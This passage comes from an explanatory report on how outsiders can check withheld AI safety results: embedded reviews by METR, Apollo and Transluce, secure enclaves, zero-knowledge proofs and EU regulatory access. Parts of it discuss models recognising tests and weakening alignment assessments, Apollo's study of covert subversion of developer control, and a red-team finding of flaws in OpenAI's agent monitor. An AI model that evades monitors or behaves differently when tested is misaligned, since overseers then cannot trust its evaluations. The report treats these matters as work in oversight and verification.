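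METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

METR judged the redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to a disagreement between the two organisations. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted argument, about how much more capable its newer models were, and Anthropic added some detail to the public report. A year later the redactions were far larger. METR was free to comment, and mainly used that freedom to warn readers.

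In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the conclusion, this time that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, METR found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had undermined the alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

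The most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument left out the danger that AI could speed up research considerably before being able to automate it fully.

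METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic's evidence didn't justify its conclusion.

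That report had no marked redactions for METR to assess. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring, and METR didn't examine whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. A marked redaction shows readers that something is missing. When a company instead summarises a private dataset in a sentence, readers may not realise how much they are taking on trust.

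By October 2026, Anthropic had decided to put reviewers inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR received company equipment and desks.

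### The terms of a review

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a separate commitment under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

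Three of these arrangements are public in enough detail to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and people | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Six weeks | Four months, six people |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
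| What the reviewer can reveal about the limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions limit the conclusions, and which statements OpenAI wouldn't confirm |

A narrow scope does no harm if the conclusion is equally narrow. Transluce will examine a selection of OpenAI's tests and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on what it can publish is more damaging. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will be able to study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so the rule excludes much of what only an embedded reviewer could tell them. At Anthropic, data on internal models raised the estimated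 speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

OpenAI's agreement partly makes up for this because Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on results the public never sees. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

A company that picks which records a reviewer sees can bias the result, just as a developer can by picking the prompts for a safety test. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem. OpenAI will let METR examine its largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the first phase covers no other run.

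Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This rule takes little effort to follow, and it is useful because readers can see from the refusals which parts of the conclusion rest on evidence that the reviewer never saw, though a refusal doesn't prove that a company is hiding something.

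Under an unusual rule, as Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule makes some sense because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it also means that an employee's criticism may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

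Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment for the work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but reviewers can depend on companies in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and the job offer to one of METR's staff shows how small the field is. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part, though Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

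Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't give outsiders independent confirmation that they are.

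The last term is who has the final say over publication. Anthropic could veto publication of a short review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Even so, a veto makes a series of reviews harder to interpret, because if a company can suppress the worst ones, the published ones will look favourable however careful each reviewer was.

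Anthropic has since given up the right to refuse publication of METR's risk analyses, according to the headline of a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It kept the right to require redactions. This is an improvement over a veto, which leaves readers with nothing, because they can see from even a heavily redacted report that the evidence exists and that the company removed it.

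### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The first public test of OpenAI's terms came within three weeks. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had announced that it would examine models throughout training, evaluation and internal use, with "scoped rules of access". It planned to investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert control, whether tests could provoke them to do so, whether they had done so during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

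In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Safety groups said the access was too limited to judge anything. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

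The published terms partly support each side. OpenAI had promised access only to "selected" models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), and only for the first of two stages, so it could argue that it never offered everything at once. But if Meinke's description applies to the entire pilot, it is very hard to reconcile with Apollo's plan, because a single part of one training run can't show what models did during internal use.

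The size of the team wouldn't have prevented a broader study. Six people working full time for four months would put in almost four times as much work as METR did at Anthropic. But more staff can't make up for missing records, and a thorough search of a small sample could still leave Apollo with nothing to report about the rest of OpenAI's models.

Outsiders know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it might have had to choose between quitting without explanation and publishing a reassuring report with a vague paragraph on scope. This right makes readers less likely to mistake a narrow review for a broad one, though it doesn't produce the missing evidence.

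### Whether companies act on the findings

Companies have made some changes in response to reviews. During the October 2025 review, METR's list of problems in Anthropic's report shrank from 23 to 12, and the number it considered significant fell from six to three. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, because some of the later problems were new, but METR confirmed that the published report addressed many of the earlier ones. After the critical review in May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect changes that METR had already assessed.

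Other recommendations had less visible results. In March, METR urged Anthropic to investigate more deeply how recognising tests affected its models. Anthropic seems to have followed this recommendation only in part. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures how often recognising tests influenced the model's choices but, as cheema objects, gives little indication of whether the influence was good or bad.

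OpenAI's response to a security exercise is harder to assess. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

Most of these changes improved a document or repaired software, and none involved delaying a model, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a reviewer's conclusion threatened an expensive release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded reviews may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The company could remove some of this uncertainty by stating before the review which finding would make it stop or change its plans.

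### Whether the evidence should be public

Cotra had made a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR published its assessment. She argues that auditing is premature when nobody has agreed on how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no such rules for loss of control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

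She argues that the field needs much more concrete evidence. She wants reviewers to act less like inspectors and more like scientists who form hypotheses, look for ways to test them and publish what they find. Readers would still have to trust that reviewers weren't lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult judgements.

Cotra expects publication to have three benefits. Companies could copy and test one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Careless or overly friendly reviewers would also be exposed, because readers can tell very little about the quality of a review from its verdict alone.

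Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

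Apollo instead wants embedded reviewers to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, a method it adapts from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo and Cotra disagree mainly about whether companies' claims are precise enough for this to work. Apollo's claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" is fairly precise, because a single clear example would refute it. A claim that overall catastrophic risk is "very low" is vaguer, and METR's divided verdicts on such claims suggest that Cotra is right to consider them too imprecise.

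Anthropic cites the risk of misuse and the need for commercial secrecy as reasons for both redaction and confidential review. It argues that giving reviewers deep access can narrow the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. It also wants reviewers to be experts in how tests can go wrong, to own no shares in the company, and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

Readers did learn more because METR's review was confidential. Anthropic would almost certainly not have posted its forecasts for a future model online, so without confidentiality there would probably have been no review, and readers would still have had only the statement that the speed-up was below two. Anthropic's concern about accelerating its rivals is also a safety concern. Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another applies best to safety methods, which rivals could adopt without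 necessarily building more powerful models.

But confidential review works best when the private evidence is easy to interpret, and the evidence METR saw was not. Confidentiality also makes a review hard to repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A second team could reproduce METR's benchmark estimate from published scores, but it would need Anthropic's permission to see the rest of the evidence before it could reproduce METR's overall judgement. Cotra's argument is stronger for a measure as new as research acceleration, and Anthropic should have to justify each redaction individually.

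METR's reviews at Anthropic concern catastrophic risks, but the same arrangement would be much easier to apply to violation rates from the everyday content tests in Google's model cards. To check the 5.4-point multilingual rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reviewer would need both models' violation rates, the number of prompts, the grading instructions and a sample of responses to grade without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewer could then publish a range, such as "between 5% and 10%", without disclosing any prompts.

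## Proving a test result without revealing the model or the test

A human reviewer can check a withheld failure rate only by looking at confidential material, and sometimes the developer and an outside evaluator each have material they won't show the other. The developer keeps its model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, secret because anyone who obtains them can run the model. The evaluator keeps its test prompts secret so that they don't end up in the developer's training data.

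In practice, the developer usually keeps its model private, and the evaluator has to reveal its test. The evaluator sends its prompts through an API, the developer's servers receive them as plain text, and the evaluator relies on a promise that nobody will keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that contracts and no-logging promises can't rule out an accidental leak. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

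Two techniques can prove a test result without revealing the model or the test. A secure enclave runs the test on a computer that neither the developer nor the evaluator can look inside. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer run the test on its own machines and then prove mathematically that it calculated the result correctly.

### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a processor environment that encrypts data in use, so the machine's operator cannot read it. An ordinary cloud computer may encrypt stored files and network traffic, but it decrypts data in memory to work on it, where the operator can read it. A test in an enclave works roughly as follows.

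1. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in the hardware and disappears when the enclave stops, so an engineer who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
2. As the machine loads each layer of software, it calculates the layer's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. This step is called measurement. Each layer measures the next before handing over control.
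3. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key that it derives from secrets built in by the manufacturer. The result is an *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware identifying the software it is running. It includes a random number from the person checking it, so the operator can't reuse an old one.
4. The checker compares the hashes with the expected ones. A hash alone doesn't reveal what a program does, so the programmers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash.
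5. If the hashes match, the developer uploads its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted prompts. Both approve the program that will use them.
6. The enclave runs the program, releases the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The program may contain trade secrets, which makes the fifth step harder. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, as long as the redacted parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The other side can't read the redacted code but knows it can't leak the data.

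Enclaves still require trust in the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed and whose keys sign the attestation. Attackers can exploit flaws in the hardware without the manufacturer's help, so Trask and colleagues are somewhat optimistic when they say that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) list several known kinds of attack, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one of those enclaves could then leak the weights or the prompts.

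### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's private benchmark while keeping each secret from the other organisation. Google supplied the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and the cloud computer. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts from its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the evaluation, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, provided the program for uploading and approving the material. Twenty-three of the paper's 30 authors are affiliated with Google or OpenMined.

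The test ran on a single Google Cloud machine. Its Intel processor encrypted the main memory, and its NVIDIA H100 GPU had its own confidential mode. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its staff judge them. If the enclave worked as intended, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and AVERI never saw the weights. In the general design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but here AVERI received the responses. The hardware could therefore be used to verify how the model produced its responses, but not how AVERI graded them.

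The paper doesn't publish a violation rate or the number of prompts. It also gives no score for a second test, in which Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The paper shows that several organisations could agree on the software, load their confidential data and get responses out, but not how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. The method lets the parties choose who receives the result, so they could have published it.

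Even so, the test went well beyond a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. The pilot ran GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public, on five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the software could coordinate an enclave with a GPU, but it didn't protect two organisations' proprietary assets.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the 2026 test. Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. The enclave's operating system has public source code and published hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce individual builds because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the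 attestation.

These weaknesses matter more together because Google supplied the code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect, the operating system that nobody could rebuild, and the attestation service that verified the setup. Google also owned the model and was the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have been much harder than reading an API log. But an enclave is supposed to protect its users without relying on the cloud company's good conduct, and AVERI still partly relied on Google's. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent attestation service, would remove much of that dependence.

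Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. Larger models remain difficult because they need many GPUs working together, and this test used one GPU.

### Linking an audit to the model people use

AVERI's test covered one set of weights on one occasion. Schnabl and colleagues designed the three-stage Attestable Audits protocol to connect a test like this to later conversations with users.

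In an optional first step, the developer loads its full model into an enclave, which compresses it and publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. For the audit, the developer loads the encrypted model into a new enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave calculates one overall score and signs an attestation that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the prompts. This attestation goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model, a third enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log and aborts if it doesn't. With each answer, the user receives an attestation connecting the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score.

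Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, so the team used a compressed model and compared it with a less compressed version on a GPU. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
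| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction says an enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the paper's figures imply about 48 times (5.80 / 0.12). The 21.7 is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself only about doubles the cost, and most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU.

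A safety test of 10,000 prompts with 200 tokens each would cost about $116 in the enclave, compared with $2.40 on the GPU. The money would hardly matter, but the test would take one enclave more than 12 days. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, and Google's use of an H100 the following year suggests that the speed problem is largely solved for models that fit on one GPU.

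Faster hardware won't fix the problem shown in the last column of the table, where the scores in the first three rows differ even though they are for the same compressed model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random variation in its responses. If a developer ran the same model twice in an enclave and got 2.4% and then 1.7%, it would have genuine attestations for both scores and could announce a 29% relative improvement without having changed the model. It could also repeat a test until it got a good score. A public log would expose this only if the enclave recorded every run automatically.

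The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. An attestation that one model is a compressed form of another therefore doesn't show that the two would fail equally often.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that shows a computation was done correctly but doesn't reveal its secret inputs. It needs no special hardware, so readers don't have to trust Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon, though they do have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

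The developer first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations, which all hold only if every step is correct. Software encodes the intermediate values so that a single wrong step would corrupt most of the encoding. A checker can therefore test a few random points and be almost certain that there were no errors. The kind of proof used here, a *zkSNARK*, is short, and the developer can publish it once for everyone to check.

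*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to test scores. The system runs the model on the test, then proves that the model produced each answer and combines the proofs into one package. In the simplest version, anyone can read the model's answers and calculate the score. A more elaborate version adds a proof of how many answers were correct and publishes only that total. A developer with a secret prompt set would need this second version.

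The method was extremely slow in 2024, as these results show.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

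Proving time depends mainly on how many operations a model performs, which is why nanoGPT took far longer than an image generator four times its size. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates. At 46 minutes per token, a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours, although several machines could share the work. Frontier models are more than a million times larger than nanoGPT, so South and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not yet handle them.

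Even if zero-knowledge proofs were faster, the developer would still have to see the prompts, because it has to run its model on them to make the proof. The proof can hide the prompts from the public, so it suits a company proving something about its own private test, such as the one behind Google's model cards. AVERI needed an enclave instead because it wanted to keep its prompts from Google.

### FlashProve

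Proving has since become much faster. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had been closing the speed gap between proving and ordinary use over the previous two years. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) then introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model and then proves that a particular response came from that model. Anthropic presents it as a defence against tampering and secret model substitution, and as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

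The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second, averaged over a batch of requests. That is about 9 milliseconds per token, for a model 1.6 million times larger than the nanoGPT that took 46 minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17 tokens per second for a single request. Much of the gain comes from proving only the active parameters and handling many requests together after the model has answered them.

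Committing to the weights takes the provider about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That would be too much computation for every ChatGPT conversation, but it is practical for a safety test. Proving 10,000 responses of 1,024 tokens from each of two models would take one H100 about 52 hours.

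FlashProve can't yet prove failure rates, though. It proves individual responses, so a reader would have to download about 376 GB of proofs for those 20,000 responses and then grade them. Keeping the responses private would require an additional proof covering the grading and counting, like the one South and colleagues describe. If the grader were also a large AI model, the developer would have to prove its calculations too, which could double the cost. FlashProve also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out long conversations and most tasks for AI agents.

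The software may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main properties and the correctness of a slow reference verifier it built. But Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly. The description "intermediate progress", which Constantin (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, seems right.

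The model that FlashProve proves also differs from the one a provider runs, because FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic while commercial systems use faster, approximate decimal arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the two can give different answers in long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove an answer that its model gave.

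Song's alternative works with the commercial system as it is and reduces the work by checking random samples of the calculation, so it tolerates some cheating. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, which usually affects a whole response. Those settings are far too loose for a safety test, because a developer could insert a refusal at the start of each answer and let the model continue from there. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and the check might still miss a few inserted words.

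### Proving a claim about two models

South and colleagues suggest that a company could use a private benchmark to prove that its models are improving. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model's violation rate, but we can work out what such a proof would establish.

Suppose a developer has an old model, a new model, a secret set of 10,000 prompts and a grading program. Before the test, it publishes a commitment to each of them. It then runs both models on all the prompts and grades the responses. Call the number of failures a for the old model and b for the new one. The developer can choose to prove either of these claims:

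"the relative reduction is at least 80%", which is true if a is above zero and 5 × b ≤ a

"the new rate is below 1%", which is true if b < 100.

The proof shows that the committed models, prompts and grader produced counts that satisfy the chosen condition, without revealing a or b. An enclave could do the same by releasing only the word "true". The invented results below show why the choice of claim matters.

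| Old failures | New failures | Reduction of at least 80%? | New rate below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (4%) | 60 (0.6%) | True (85%) | True |
| 5,000 (50%) | 900 (9%) | True (82%) | False |
| 100 (1%) | 60 (0.6%) | False (40%) | True |
| 5 (0.05%) | 1 (0.01%) | True (80%) | True |

A proof of the 80% reduction shows that the figure was calculated correctly, but it reveals nothing about the absolute rate beyond what the figure itself does. Proving that the new rate is below 1% gives an upper limit, although it doesn't show whether the new model is better than the old one.

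In the last row, the proven reduction is based on only six failures. Cryptography doesn't remove sampling error, so the claim should allow for it. For example, if the developer proved that the new model failed on at most 82 of 10,000 independent prompts, the top of the usual 95% confidence interval would be just under 1%. Readers need the number of prompts to calculate this, and the developer can publish it without revealing the prompts themselves.

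Each additional claim reveals a little more about the number of failures. If outsiders could choose the limit and get a true or false answer each time, they could halve the possible range with each question and find the exact number in 14 questions. So a developer that wants to keep the level secret has to restrict how many claims it proves about one test.

The same technique could improve on the child-safety thresholds in Google's model cards. Google could commit to its limit once and prove that each new model stayed below it. Readers would then know that Google hadn't loosened the limit between models, though not how strict it was. The commitment would have to include a long random number, because otherwise anyone could try every plausible percentage until one matched.

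### What has to be bound to the proof

The commitment in this example shows that the developer used the same 10,000 prompts for both models, but not that the prompts resemble real use or are difficult enough to reveal failures. South and colleagues suggest proving separate facts about a committed dataset, which could include the number of prompts in each language. To estimate a production rate, a developer could commit to a log of real requests and prove that it drew the prompts from the log at random, but outsiders would still have to trust that the log was complete. If people wrote the prompts to provoke failures, somebody has to read them to judge their quality. A reviewer could do this in confidence and sign the commitment to show which prompts they had approved.

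The developer also has to commit to the prompts before it sees the results, so that it can't try 50 prompt sets and prove only the most flattering result. It has to commit to the model's random choices in advance too. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a developer could otherwise generate several answers to each prompt and prove only the safest. Song's design commits the provider to a rule for these random choices, but it doesn't stop a provider from changing its own random input until it gets an answer it likes.

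The grader raises a similar problem. Binding the grading program to the proof shows that the same program graded both models, but not that its errors affected both equally. The developer could also commit to human labels for a random sample of responses and prove how often the grader agreed with them for each model. If people do all the grading, as AVERI's staff did, they would have to sign their decisions, and readers would still depend on their judgement.

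A developer could also run the test honestly on a cautious model and then serve users a different one. Or it could serve the tested model with different hidden instructions or without a safety filter, either of which can change the violation rate even with the same weights. The commitment would therefore have to cover the whole configuration. Song's design includes hidden instructions but treats separate filters as models that need their own commitments.

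Attestable Audits solves the problem of substituted weights by issuing an attestation with every answer, but only if the service runs in enclaves. That may not suit every company. Song notes that the usual GPU-based attestation doesn't cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. AVERI tested Gemini on an NVIDIA GPU, and the paper on that test describes no way for customers to check that Google's public service uses the same weights.

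South and colleagues propose that a provider give zero-knowledge proofs only for particular answers that users or auditors challenge after it has given them. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in every 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time. The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. Auditors would also have to investigate a failed challenge before calling it fraud, because differences in arithmetic could have caused it.

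## Reporting withheld figures to a regulator

Outside reviews and cryptographic proofs need the developer's consent. Anthropic could drop part of METR's review midway, and no company has to prove anything about its tests. A government can compel a company to hand over its figures, though the government may then withhold them from the public.

A developer can have a duty to tell a regulator about its tests without having to disclose the actual rates. It can often meet that duty with a sentence such as "the model stayed below our threshold", which leaves the official no better informed than a reader of Google's model cards.

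Two examples of withheld rates illustrate how the rules work in practice. The first is the share of Google's multilingual prompts on which Gemini 3.8 Flash broke the company's content policies. Outsiders know only that this share is at least 5.4%. In the second example, which is hypothetical, a developer announces that its safeguards now let through 80% fewer requests for help with biological weapons, but gives neither the old rate nor the new one. Both examples assume that the law in question covers the model.

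### What the EU's AI Office can see

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find, but the Act doesn't specify which rates they must measure.

The details are in the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). The Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

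According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must give a *model report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before they place a model on the market. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, and to explain how the provider scored each test and how the scores compare across versions of the model. The provider may not redact the Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

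In effect, this requires developers to disclose an absolute level. The developer with the 80% claim would have to show the AI Office both rates, because weapons are one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Whether Google would have to disclose its multilingual rate is less clear. The Code mentions hateful content and child sexual abuse material among the risks that signatories should consider, but Google could decide that mostly mild violations don't add up to a systemic risk and leave the rate out.

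Each model report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These show officials what the test was like, but officials can't use them to check the rate. If a model fails 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five random samples contain no failures (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

The public gets much less. A signatory has to publish a summary of its model report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary must still include a "high-level" description of the results, but this needn't contain any numbers. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or safer.

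Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models on the market before the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

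The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's documents aren't enough to show whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Each request must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.

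The AI Office could use these powers to settle questions that outsiders can't. If Google's multilingual rate became relevant to an investigation, it could demand the test materials and rerun the test on both Gemini models. The Commission still has to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations in separate rules, so the procedure may be slow.

Even then, the public might not hear the result. Article 92 does not require the Office to publish the outcome of an evaluation, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Office could probably still say that a company's claim was false, since that alone would reveal no trade secret.

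### What California requires developers to publish

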